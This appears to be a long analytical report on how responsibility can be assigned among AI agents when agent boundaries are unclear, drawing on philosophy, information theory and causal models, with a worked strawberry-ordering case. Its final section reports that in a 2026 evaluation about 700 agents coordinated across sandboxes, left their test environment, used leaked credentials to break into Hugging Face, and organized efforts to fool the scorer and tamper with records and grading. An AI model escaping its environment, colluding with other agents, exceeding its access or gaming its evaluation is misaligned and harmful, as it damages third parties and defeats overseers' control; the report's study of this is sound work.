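# Assigning responsibility in AI organizations when it is unclear where one agent ends and another begins

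## What has to be settled before anyone in an AI organization can be held responsible

An AI organization is a set of AI agents that divide work, pass messages and produce joint results. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and starts or hires other agents to do them. When such an organization causes harm, the people harmed will want to know which agent did it, and nobody can answer that without knowing where one agent ends and another begins. Boundary detection uses formal methods to determine this from behavior or causal structure. These methods can give several answers for the same data, and courts, auditors and regulators then have to decide how to proceed.

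Suppose a grocery wholesaler runs a purchasing agent. The agent starts three copies of itself, one to collect quotes, one to check figures and one to place orders, and it hires a forecasting agent that another company operates. The forecasting agent misreads a unit and predicts demand for 9,000 crates of strawberries instead of 900. The checking copy compares the figure with last year's sales and tells the original agent that it looks ten times too high, but the original agent never forwards the message. The ordering copy, whose context contains only the forecast, orders 9,000 crates from a farm cooperative. The wholesaler cancels a week later, and the cooperative loses $150,000 on fruit that nobody else will take.

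At least seven things could be "the agent" in this story:

- the model weights, the trained numbers that the orchestrator and its three copies share
- the instance, one running copy of a model with its own context and task (the wholesaler has four, and the forecaster is a fifth)
- the conversation, one continuous thread of text, even if the provider switches to a different model halfway through
- the role, say "purchasing manager", which a written instruction describes and any instance can fill
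- the team, meaning the orchestrator and its copies, with or without the forecaster
- the whole deployment, which takes in every agent the wholesaler runs, including those that never touched the strawberries
- the company that runs the deployment

Philosophers debate much the same list of units, but they ask which of them might have a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the arguments. The weights are a poor candidate because they do not change during a conversation and they produce very different behavior in different contexts. Blaming them would also implicate the same model wherever other customers run it. David Chalmers favors the conversation, because a provider can change models in the middle of one. Beckmann and Butlin defend the instance, along with two views that tie the individual to a persona, the character a model adopts. Their argument for the instance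 is that a model's attention layers carry forward far more information from earlier words than the transcript preserves. Copies that exchange only written messages lack that link, which is a reason to count the checking copy and the ordering copy as two, apart from any context both inherited from the orchestrator.

The role is an unreliable unit for assigning responsibility. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) showed experimentally that a deployed agent could resume a conversation, apparently appropriately, while identifying itself as the underlying model instead of the persona its operator had given it. The experiments cover one model family and one deployment setup, so it is unclear how common the failure is. Still, an unbroken conversation log is weak evidence that one role was active throughout. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single, clearly correct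 way to decide what counts as one of these systems.

### What each kind of responsibility requires

People use "responsible" for several different things, and some of them need a count of the agents much more than others do.

| Term | Meaning | Does it need a count of agents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | An act or omission contributed to the outcome | Not for a single event (no inflated forecast, no oversized order). Yes, once someone divides the contribution among agents |
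| Moral responsibility | The agent contributed, and had the knowledge and control to do otherwise | Yes |
| Accountability | A duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge and sanction it | Not if a named person or office holds the duty. Yes, if the AI agent itself has to answer |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay compensation or bear punishment for a harm | Often not, since the law can go straight to a company. Yes, if the sanction falls on an AI agent |
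| Audit | An examination of records, algorithms, data and design against a standard | Not for recording events. Yes, for findings about how a particular agent behaves |

The entry for moral responsibility follows the standard view, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson states in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome when their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Audit and accountability overlap in practice. The European Commission's expert guidelines, as summarized in Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), list auditability and clear routes to redress as parts of accountability.

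Moral responsibility is the kind that depends most on how many agents there are, because it requires cause, knowledge and control in the same agent. In the strawberry case, the checking copy and the orchestrator had the warning, and the ordering copy placed the order. The log is the same whether the four instances are one agent or four. If they are one agent, that agent had the warning and ordered anyway, which looks like negligence. If they are four, the ordering copy acted without the warning, and the checking copy gave a warning but had no power to stop the order. Only the orchestrator still seems at fault, and only for an omission.

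Liability is easier to settle, because the cooperative can sue the wholesaler without anyone counting the AI agents. The difficulty returns when the wholesaler tries to recover part of the money from the forecasting company, because someone then has to decide which of the two each act belongs to. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this kind of link between an AI's acts and a human "thin" identity, and use "thick" identity for identifying the AI agent itself as a unit with stable goals.

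### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the older version of this difficulty "the problem of many hands". Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. He rejected the two usual responses, hierarchical and collective responsibility, because he argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed instead personal responsibility, which rests on the causal and volitional tests above, and analyzed which excuses defeat it.

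The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" matters a great deal for AI agents. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. In the case of the ordering copy, any copy with the same weights and context would very probably have placed the same order, so the excuse is almost literally true. If the copies are separate agents, Thompson's reply answers the excuse, but if they are one agent, no answer is needed because there is no "someone else."

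He assesses each person's responsibility in turn, which he can do because each official has one body, a name and an office. His later work keeps that assumption, but he concedes there that even after an inquiry has blamed every individual as far as it fairly can, the harm may exceed the sum of their faults. His remedy is to appoint independent, well-informed overseers to find and correct defects in the organization's structure, so that next time there is somebody to blame for leaving a defect in place. As he says, this creates more hands. The wholesaler could do the same without a theory of AI agents, by making one employee answerable for whether warnings reach the ordering copy. But the remedy is meant for future harms and does little for the cooperative's existing loss.

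Several writers have applied the problem to AI. In a human hierarchy, the chain of command helps settle who bears final responsibility. In a multi-agent system, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), the orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while the sub-agent has operational control but lacks the wider context. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing work by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, describes AI supply chains in which a company's role can change from one transaction to the next. These cases are harder than Thompson's, but an investigator can still list the sub-agents or companies, and the dispute is over what each of them did.

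### When the count itself is open

Arbel and colleagues describe a scenario that also lacks a settled list of agents. A household's AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult a service that runs on another company's model, send out a cluster of small, cheap agents, and coordinate with a home device. Along the way, one of the AIs uses a defense contractor's network without authorization. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the small agents are separate actors or parts of the larger ones. Reading their messages more closely would not obviously settle either question.

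A few terms make this easier to handle. A grouping is any way of dividing an organization's members into separate agents, and it is a partition if no member belongs to two groups. A candidate grouping is one that a boundary-detection method, or a court or auditor, has reason to accept. The question is underdetermined when two or more candidates remain after all the relevant data are in. In the strawberry case that could come about in at least four ways:

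- Nested: the checking and ordering copies pass the test for being one agent, and so does the larger set that adds the orchestrator and the quote-collecting copy.
- Overlapping: the forecaster belongs with the wholesaler's team and equally with the forecasting company's own fleet of agents.
- Tied: a method scores "checking copy with orchestrator, ordering copy alone" exactly as high as "ordering copy with orchestrator, checking copy alone".
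- Dependent on the measure: a method based on how much information the members share puts the forecaster inside the team, and a method based on common goals puts it outside.

Underdetermination is easy to confuse with ignorance. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether any further record would change the answer. In the household story, the small agents have shut down by the time the investigators arrive, and nobody claims the one that authorized a suspicious route. This is ignorance, because there is a fact about who operated that agent, and better records would have revealed it. But the question of whether the eighteen assistants are one agent could stay open even with a perfect log of every message.

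Not knowing which agent acted calls for a different response than having no single right way to group instances into agents. When the facts are unknown, a court has reason to demand that companies keep logs, to draw inferences against a party that deleted them, or to assign probabilities to the possible culprits. When no grouping is uniquely right, there is no fact for such probabilities to describe. The remaining options are to adopt a rule or to define the purpose of the count more narrowly, since a count made for setting access permissions may reasonably differ from one made for assigning blame. Much of what engineers currently propose addresses missing knowledge. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), for instance, found that responsibility in present agentic systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable, and traced this partly to the lack of verifiable identity and reliable authentication.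 Both would be well worth having because they would show which instance sent which message, but they would not settle whether two authenticated instances make one agent.

### When a group is a responsible agent in its own right

One way to avoid counting members is to hold the group responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the leading account of when this makes sense in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, and List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives a compact version. An entity is an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and a capacity to act on its environment in line with both. It is fit to be held responsible if it also meets three further conditions:

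- Moral agency: it can make judgments about what is right and wrong in its choices, and those judgments can guide it.
- Relevant information: it has the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to that information.
- Free choice: it has the freedom and control that making the choices requires.

List's motivating case is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. This mismatch is a responsibility gap. List argues that a gap does not by itself prove that the group is responsible, since a freak stampede of pedestrians may involve no wrongdoing at all. The company differs from the pedestrians because it has an organized way of forming judgments and acting on them.

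That structure can produce conclusions that no member holds. List uses a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant did an act, whether a contract prohibited it, and whether the contract was valid. Each judge answers "no" to a different question, so each would find the defendant not liable. But each question gets a "yes" from two of the three judges, so a court that reasons from its majority answers will find liability. An AI organization could easily reach a decision this way. If three copies vote separately on each condition for a payment, the organization could approve a payment that every copy would refuse if asked directly. It would be odd to hold any one copy responsible for that decision.

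The group's responsibility does not cancel that of individuals. People who design the group, act for it or authorize its conduct can each be held responsible for that role, though List sees no reason why their shares should add up to the whole.

These conditions help only partly with the strawberries. Arguably, the team of four meets the information condition and the ordering copy does not, because the warning had reached the orchestrator. But the conditions can only be applied to a candidate someone has already proposed, and more than one candidate can meet them. If the team of four does, the team with the forecaster may too. The conditions for bare agency are especially permissive (List notes that a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting them). The condition on moral agency is far more demanding, and whether any present AI organization meets it is an open question, but it is a threshold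 and does not rank the groups that meet it.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites corporate law as a sign that the problem is tractable, since the law already holds a firm liable as a single entity. The precedent is real, but a firm's boundary is set by registration before any harm occurs, and a swarm of agents that forms for an afternoon has no comparable registration. List proposes that society license powerful groups to operate in high-stakes settings only if they can show procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. This could extend to AI organizations, provided the license specifies who the members are.

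### Whether AI responsibility gaps are an old problem

A second literature on responsibility gaps is about machines. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the usual argument that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but the developer of an AI agent cannot predict what it will do and so lacks the control that responsibility requires. On this view, the agent may then commit a crime for which no one is responsible. Accountability frameworks all assume at least one identifiable agent with enough causal involvement and enough access to information, and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a proof that this assumption must fail once the agents' autonomy passes a computable threshold. The proof concerns a formal model, which a given deployment may not fit. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

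Joan Llorca Albareda argues that the AI responsibility gap is a problem ethics already had, which would make much of this debate less important. He outlined the argument in *Uncovering the Gap* (2024) and developed it in full in *Uncovering the gap* (2025). On his account, the gap depends on a failure of control, and its nature depends on what kind of agent an AI system is. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should understand them through the idea of a responsible collective. If they are moral agents that cannot bear responsibility, or are not moral agents at all, the gap is the problem of many hands. Da Silva's *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022) similarly concludes that AI raises no unique regulatory norms, because agreements that transfer responsibility for an AI to another party work only by applying norms of group responsibility that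 we can justify independently.

The many-hands branch is the stronger one. If AI systems bear no responsibility, only people and companies are left, and those can be counted even when the boundaries between AI agents are unclear. One objection is that what each person answers for still depends on how the agents are grouped. If the forecaster is part of the team, its misreading is a fault in the system that a manager at the wholesaler was supervising. If it is separate, the misreading is bad data from a supplier she may have had good reason to trust. But a contract or a statute could settle who answers for the forecaster without settling how many agents there were, so the objection weakens this branch without defeating it.

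The collective branch has a bigger problem, because it requires a collective with a clear boundary, and the strawberry case has at least two candidates, the team with the forecaster and the team without it. The choice between the branches can also depend on how the instances are grouped. Even if AI agents can bear responsibility, counting the instances as four gives a case of many hands, while counting them as one gives a single agent that ignored its own warning. The reduction works for any one grouping, but it doesn't determine which grouping to use.

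Human organizations also have blurred boundaries, as in joint ventures or when one firm lends workers to another. This supports the claim that AI has not created a new kind of moral problem. But a dispute over which firm a borrowed worker belongs to does not change how many workers there are. With AI, the number of agents is part of the dispute, because it depends on whether one counts instances, conversations or roles. Da Silva may well be right that no new norm of blame is necessary, but the cooperative's lawyers would still need a rule for deciding which of these units the existing norm applies to.

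## A three-agent organization that can be divided in several ways

Biologists also have trouble counting individuals. The ants in a colony are not physically joined, but most workers never reproduce, and the colony persists and adapts much as an animal does, so it is unclear whether the individual is the ant or the colony. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) tried to settle such cases by calculation. They wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could run on raw measurements without knowing what kind of life to expect. They proposed that an individual is a set of parts whose past carries information about its own future.

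The idea suits AI organizations because it needs only a record of states over time, which companies can keep. It also gives more than one answer for an organization small enough to work through by hand.

### How much of its own future a group carries

The measure rests on mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to describe how much of a signal survives a noisy channel. In plain words, the mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. In symbols, with H for uncertainty (entropy):

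H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here p(x) is the probability of each value x, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If X is a fair coin toss, I(X;Y) is 1 bit when Y is an exact copy of X and 0 when Y is a separate toss.

Krakauer and colleagues treat a group's present state as the sender and its next state as the receiver. They call the result autonomy:

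autonomy of S = I(S now; S next)

A second quantity, non-closure, is the extra information that the environment supplies about the group's next state. To find a boundary, an investigator starts with a small set, adds one part at a time, and checks whether autonomy rises and non-closure falls. When adding parts no longer improves the prediction, the set is the individual. Adding an animal's metabolism to its motor system helps predict what it will do next, but adding another animal's legs probably does not.

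Krakauer and colleagues expect this procedure to find individuals inside other individuals, as cells sit inside bodies, and they treat individuality as a matter of degree. Biologists can accept both, but they create a problem for a court that has to name one defendant. The court also has difficulty singling out part of an organization, because Krakauer and colleagues prove that autonomy never falls as a set grows, so no part can have a higher total autonomy than the whole. The whole also has a non-closure of zero if nothing outside it was recorded.

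### Planner, drafter and checker

The following example is original to this report. A planner P, a drafter D and a checker C each hold one bit. The starting bits are random and independent, and all three agents update simultaneously. At each step, D and C copy P's bit, and P tosses a fair coin to decide whether to copy D's bit or C's. It is as if P sends out an instruction and then reads one of the two replies.

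To get the autonomy of a set, take the uncertainty in its next state and subtract what remains once its current state is known.

- {P, D}: D's next bit is P's current bit, and P's next bit comes from D or C. These are two unrelated random bits, so the uncertainty is 2. Knowing the current P and D settles D's next bit completely. P's next bit will match D's current bit three times in four, because half the time P copies D, and the other half it copies C, which agrees with D by luck half the time. The uncertainty left in a three-to-one bet is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811. The autonomy is 2 − 0.811 = 1.19 bits.
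- {P, C}: the same calculation with C in place of D, so 1.19 bits.
- {D, C}: both next bits are copies of P, which is outside the set, and the current D and C carry no information about P. The autonomy is 0.
- Any single agent: its next bit comes entirely from the others, so 0.
- {P, D, C}: the next state has only 2 bits of uncertainty, because D and C receive the same bit. If all three current bits are known, only the coin is open, and it matters only when D and C differ, which is half the time. That leaves 0.5, so the autonomy is 1.50 bits.

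The whole organization necessarily has the highest total. One natural correction, which Krakauer and colleagues do not make, is to divide by the number of members. The two pairs then tie at 0.594 bits per member, ahead of the whole organization at 0.50. The pairs overlap because both include P.

An investigator could conclude from these scores that no agent on its own carries information about its future, at least over one step. The planner belongs to every set that scores above zero, so the drafter and checker do not form a unit without it. But the scores can't be used to tell whether the agent is the planner and drafter, the planner and checker, or all three. This matters if a bad draft gets through. If the planner and drafter are one agent, the checker was an outside control that failed. If the planner and checker are one agent, the drafter looks more like a supplier whose work they accepted.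 A formula for dividing the blame, such as the Shapley value, can't resolve this because it requires a list of players as input.

More data would not break the tie, because the organization's rules are completely known. Swapping the names of D and C leaves the organization exactly as it was, so any method that looks only at structure and behavior has to give {P, D} and {P, C} the same score. Real agents would rarely be so symmetrical, but a small asymmetry would not help much. If P copied D 51% of the time, {P, D} would score 0.598 bits per member and {P, C} would score 0.590, and it would be strange for anyone's liability to depend on that difference.

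The choice between the pair and the whole is even less stable. The figures above are for the first step, starting from random bits. After that, D and C always hold the same bit because both have just copied P, and the coin no longer has any effect.

| Set | First step, total | First step, per member | Later steps, total | Later steps, per member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {P, D} | 1.19 | 0.594 | 2 | 1 |
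| {P, C} | 1.19 | 0.594 | 2 | 1 |
| {D, C} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any single agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {P, D, C} | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |

In the later steps, an investigator who starts with P and adds D reaches 2 bits and stops, because adding C gains nothing. An investigator who adds C first stops at {P, C} instead. Recording only every second step changes the answer again. Each bit has then left its agent and returned between recordings, so every agent predicts its own next recorded bit perfectly, and a single agent scores as high per member as a pair. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of time scale is critical, and that the right variables and time scales are rarely known in advance. They hope that the search for individuals will itself support some choices over others, but in this example it supports several.

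They also give a second formula for autonomy, which credits information to the environment whenever the environment has it too. In the later steps C already holds whatever D holds, so {P, D} drops to 1 bit while the whole keeps 2. The whole then scores higher both in total and per member. Both formulas are reasonable, and they differ in whether a group gets credit for knowing something that an outsider also knows.

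### Whether the group acts like a single goal-seeker

Carrying information forward is a weak criterion for agency, since a swinging pendulum does it very well. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses a test based on goals instead. A group counts as one agent if a model that treats it as a single goal-seeker predicts what the group does, including what it does when someone intervenes.

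The test compares a detailed model of the group with a simple one. The detailed model contains every member, each with its own goal and its own way of responding to the others. The simple model replaces the group with one decision-maker that has one goal. The investigator also needs a translation that turns each intervention on the members, such as a change in what one of them wants, into an intervention on the single decision-maker. The simple model is valid, and the group is an agent in it, if intervening on the members and then summarizing the result always gives the same distribution of outcomes as translating the intervention first and letting the single decision-maker choose.

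Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is actor-critic training, a common method in reinforcement learning. The actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither tries to maximize the reward, but they prove that in a one-step version, the pair is equivalent to a single agent that does. So an organization can pursue a goal that none of its members has, much as List's court could reach a verdict that no judge held.

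Jørgensen and colleagues also tried an approximate version of the test in a simulation of 1,000 citizens across 5 countries. Each citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and loses from the world's total. Each country sets its pollution level by a vote. The intervention makes some citizens want pollution less, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model treats each country as one agent with the same kind of preferences as a citizen. A neural network learned the translation by training on 1,000 sample interventions. They then tested the translation on 500 new interventions, against a baseline that always predicts the outcome that would occur with no intervention.

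| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCG (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves): payments make honest voting pay, and the country picks its citizens' joint optimum | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is less informative than it looks, because the citizens' preferences add up to a function of the same form as the country's. The one-agent model is therefore exactly right by construction, and the remaining error comes from the learning. The median result is more informative, since nothing guaranteed it. The random-dictator result is harder to interpret. Once the lot is drawn, the country behaves exactly like one agent, the dictator, and the model fails to predict an outcome that depends on the draw.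 Jørgensen and colleagues describe the result as showing how hard the translation is to learn for that rule.

They present the simulation as a proof of concept that favors simplicity over realism. Its main limitation for assigning responsibility is that the borders were fixed in advance. It tested how well each country passes as an agent, but not whether a bloc of two countries or half of one would pass as well.

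The causal test and the information measure can also give different results. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if the members' rules never change in response to anything, then under fairly mild conditions the group is not an agent in any interesting sense. P, D and C each follow a fixed copying rule whatever the others' rules are, so the organization probably contains no collective agent on the causal test, even though it contains a whole and two overlapping pairs on the information measure.

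**What counts as rational.** Suppose two agents share a payoff. If both choose 1 they get 2, if both choose 0 they get 1, and if they differ they get nothing. If each makes the best reply to what the other is doing, they can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would pick 1, so the one-agent model makes a wrong prediction and the pair fails the test. If each agent instead assumes the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair passes.

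In principle, an investigator could discover how the agents reason. But a log in which both chose 1 fits either kind of agent, so the investigator would have to intervene to tell which kind they are. The issue may come up often with AI because, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, AI agents may interact with copies of themselves or have access to one another's parameters. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does has little reason to expect to be stuck at 0.

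Anything counts as a rational agent if its goal is constant, meaning that it values every outcome equally, because whatever it does is then optimal. Such a model rules out no behavior, so it predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behavior changes in at least some circumstances. This excludes inert objects, but something that reacts erratically still qualifies if its supposed goal is constant, so an investigator also has to restrict the permitted goals. In a lawsuit, the two sides would dispute which goals to permit, since each could propose one that makes its preferred grouping fit. A court would do better to fix the list of plausible goals before it looks at the groupings.

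### Moving the boundary with a prompt

Both tests so far leave the organization unchanged. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked whether changing the agents' instructions could change the result. Each of his groups had ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In every round each agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent follows the same sensible strategy, they all adjust in the same direction and the total overshoots and undershoots the target, so it helps if the agents take different roles.

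Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts:

- Plain: the rules of the game, with advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- Persona: the same text, plus a character for each agent with a name, a job and a personality.
- Persona plus others: the same again, plus a request to think about what the other agents might guess and to adjust in a way that complements them.

His main measure of integration, which also uses mutual information, takes three agents at a time and estimates how much information their current guesses jointly carry about the group's next error, minus the amount found in shuffled data. The result was indistinguishable from zero with the plain prompt (p = 0.97) and with personas alone (p = 0.85). It was clearly positive with the third prompt, which also told agents to think about the others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Stable differences between agents, such as one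 that keeps guessing low, were more common with personas than with the plain prompt, and most common with the third prompt. Riedl concludes that prompt design can turn an aggregate of language models into an integrated collective.

Two of Riedl's other results are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. He also measured the information about two agents' next guesses that can be obtained only by combining their current guesses. That effect was significant in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and only 18% of the groups told to think about others, which is close to the reverse order. When he sorted the guesses into three size classes instead of two, the ranking depended on how he removed background trends. Only the groups told to think about others passed against a baseline of agents that mechanically follow the feedback (p = 0.025), but they were the only ones that failed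 when he removed a simple linear trend instead (p = 0.99). Riedl argues that the mechanical baseline is stricter because it isolates coordination from agents merely reacting to the same signal. That seems right for his question, but an opposing expert witness could defend using the linear trend.

A single organization is also much harder to classify than a few hundred, and after an accident there is usually only one to examine. The third test was whether the group's error predicts its own future better than the members do. Only about 3.5% of groups passed individually at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The significant result came from pooling the groups.

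The experiment covers one game. Results were broadly similar with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, although some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about one another, and the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. All of these models are from 2024 or 2025. Stronger models might coordinate without being told to, which would make a prompt matter less, or they might follow the instruction more effectively, which would make it matter more.

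A developer can change the detected boundary, and in this game doing so did little harm to performance. A few sentences in a prompt moved these groups from one side of Riedl's main test to the other, and the share of groups that won did not differ significantly between the prompts. If the law put heavier duties on integrated collectives, developers would have a reason to write prompts that keep measured integration low.

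I think the developer was not disguising anything, because the prompt really did change how the agents behaved, just as splitting a company into two firms changes its structure. But that does not show that the new boundary is a good place to put responsibility. In the three-agent example, suppose the developer removes the coin and has P always copy D. {P, D} then carries 2 bits, {P, C} carries 1, and adding C to {P, D} adds nothing. The tie is gone and the checker is outside the agent, but only because the planner no longer responds to the checker, which makes the organization worse.

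The person doing the measuring has similar freedom. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that the theory does not determine the choice of parts, target, time scale or measure of overlap. They ask researchers to justify these choices and check that the results hold under other choices. It would make sense for an auditor to fix the choices before any incident, when nobody yet knows whom they favor.

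Riedl and Rosas also point out that perfectly synchronized or cloned parts can only repeat one another's information, so a set of them will never measure as more than the sum of its parts. This seems to conflict with the intuition that identical copies are the clearest case of one agent. Copies with different contexts can still complement each other, as the copies in the strawberry case could have if the warning had been passed on.

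### Telling exact copies apart

In the later steps of the example, D and C always hold the same bit, so nothing in a log of their bits distinguishes them. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, studies this problem in cellular automata, grids of cells that all update by one fixed local rule. He disturbs one copy and tracks where the change spreads. If it never reaches the other copy, the two are separate individuals, however alike they look.

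He proves that neither ingredient of this test is enough alone:

- He constructs two systems whose histories are identical and contain the same two copies of a pattern at all times. In one system a change to the first copy never reaches the second, and in the other it arrives after a delay. No measure applied to the history alone can tell these systems apart.
- He constructs another two systems that match both in their histories and in which interventions have an effect where. In one, a moving pattern carries a change forward intact, and in the other it squeezes the change in each cell down to a single bit. Telling these apart requires measuring how much of the change arrives.

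AI instances should be unusually well suited to this kind of test. An engineer can save an instance's state, change one message in its context, and run it again to see whether it behaves differently. Investigators could do this after an incident only if the company had kept the saved states, which is a reason to require companies to keep them.

Whether the copies count as separate under this test still depends on the time scale. Flipping D's bit does not affect C's next bit, but P may copy the flipped bit, and both D and C would then receive it one step later.

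Doubrovinski partly addresses this by treating individuality as a matter of degree. His tests have a threshold, roughly the number of bits of slack allowed when judging whether a change has been passed on. He varies the threshold and treats a split into separate individuals as more robust the wider the range over which it holds. For one rule, under which each cell becomes the parity of its four neighbors, he proves that a square pattern of side q has split into four separate individuals by time q. The split holds over a range of thresholds that grows with q², the number of cells in the original square. These theorems are about deterministic grids, and he does not apply them to AI agents.

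We can do a similar exercise with P, D and C by subtracting a fixed penalty per member, in bits, from each set's first-step autonomy and seeing which set scores highest as the penalty rises. The whole organization scores highest up to a penalty of 0.311 bits. The two pairs score highest from there to 0.594, and beyond that every set has a negative score. The ranges are 0.311 and 0.283 bits wide, so persistence gives only a slight reason to prefer the whole to a pair. It gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other, since they have the same score at every penalty.

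## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents

In the three-agent example, all the rules were known, yet it was still unclear how to group the agents. In a real incident, the records are also enormous and partly unreliable. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them found a way to write to one another, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

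*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on one message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. These figures count each instance as one agent.

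### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of July 8, an agent that would name itself PHASEONE10841 asked for ideas on a message board that other agents could read. It had concluded that nobody could capture its flag through the specified flaw. Many agents were in this position, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be solved that way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 (of 898) that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

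Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check how each of them had obtained its flag, so they started several large projects to fool the scorer. The attack grew out of these projects, mainly because agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

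The attack itself took shape over about two days:

- On July 10, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board.
- Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to read private data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced it, and an agent called MARB051 dropped its earlier work to set up a place on the board for organizing the attack.
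- That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 gained the ability to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It then became one of the main coordinators and assigned other agents to "lanes".
- Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

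Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined it.

### Roles, successors and overlapping workstreams

About ten hours after the first message, a new instance with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived on the board with a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the second half of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] called PHASEONE10841 its predecessor. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

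Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* described the handover as a manager retiring in favor of a better-resourced one, with a "new boss" at the top of a hierarchy, but PHASEONE10841 kept running afterward and later reproduced another group's results. It was also the first to ask the board for Hugging Face credentials. PHASEONE[big] was not a primary coordinator of the attack and seems to have lost interest in it, so the agent that gave the most visible orders did not direct the act that caused the harm. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the projects, and Wijk and colleagues learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

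Before July 11, most of the activity belonged to three workstreams: attempts to swap the test's targets for easier ones, to tamper with records, and to tamper with the grading. Many agents worked in more than one, so the workstreams don't divide the agents into separate groups. PHASEONE[big] handed out work in all three and also sent some assignments for the attack. On July 11, hundreds of agents moved from another workstream to the attack. Agents with identical tasks also sometimes formed teams, which cut across the workstreams because the workstreams drew on agents with many different tasks.

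The agents' reasons for joining overlapped as well. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak hour:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
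| Resetting the test's target | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

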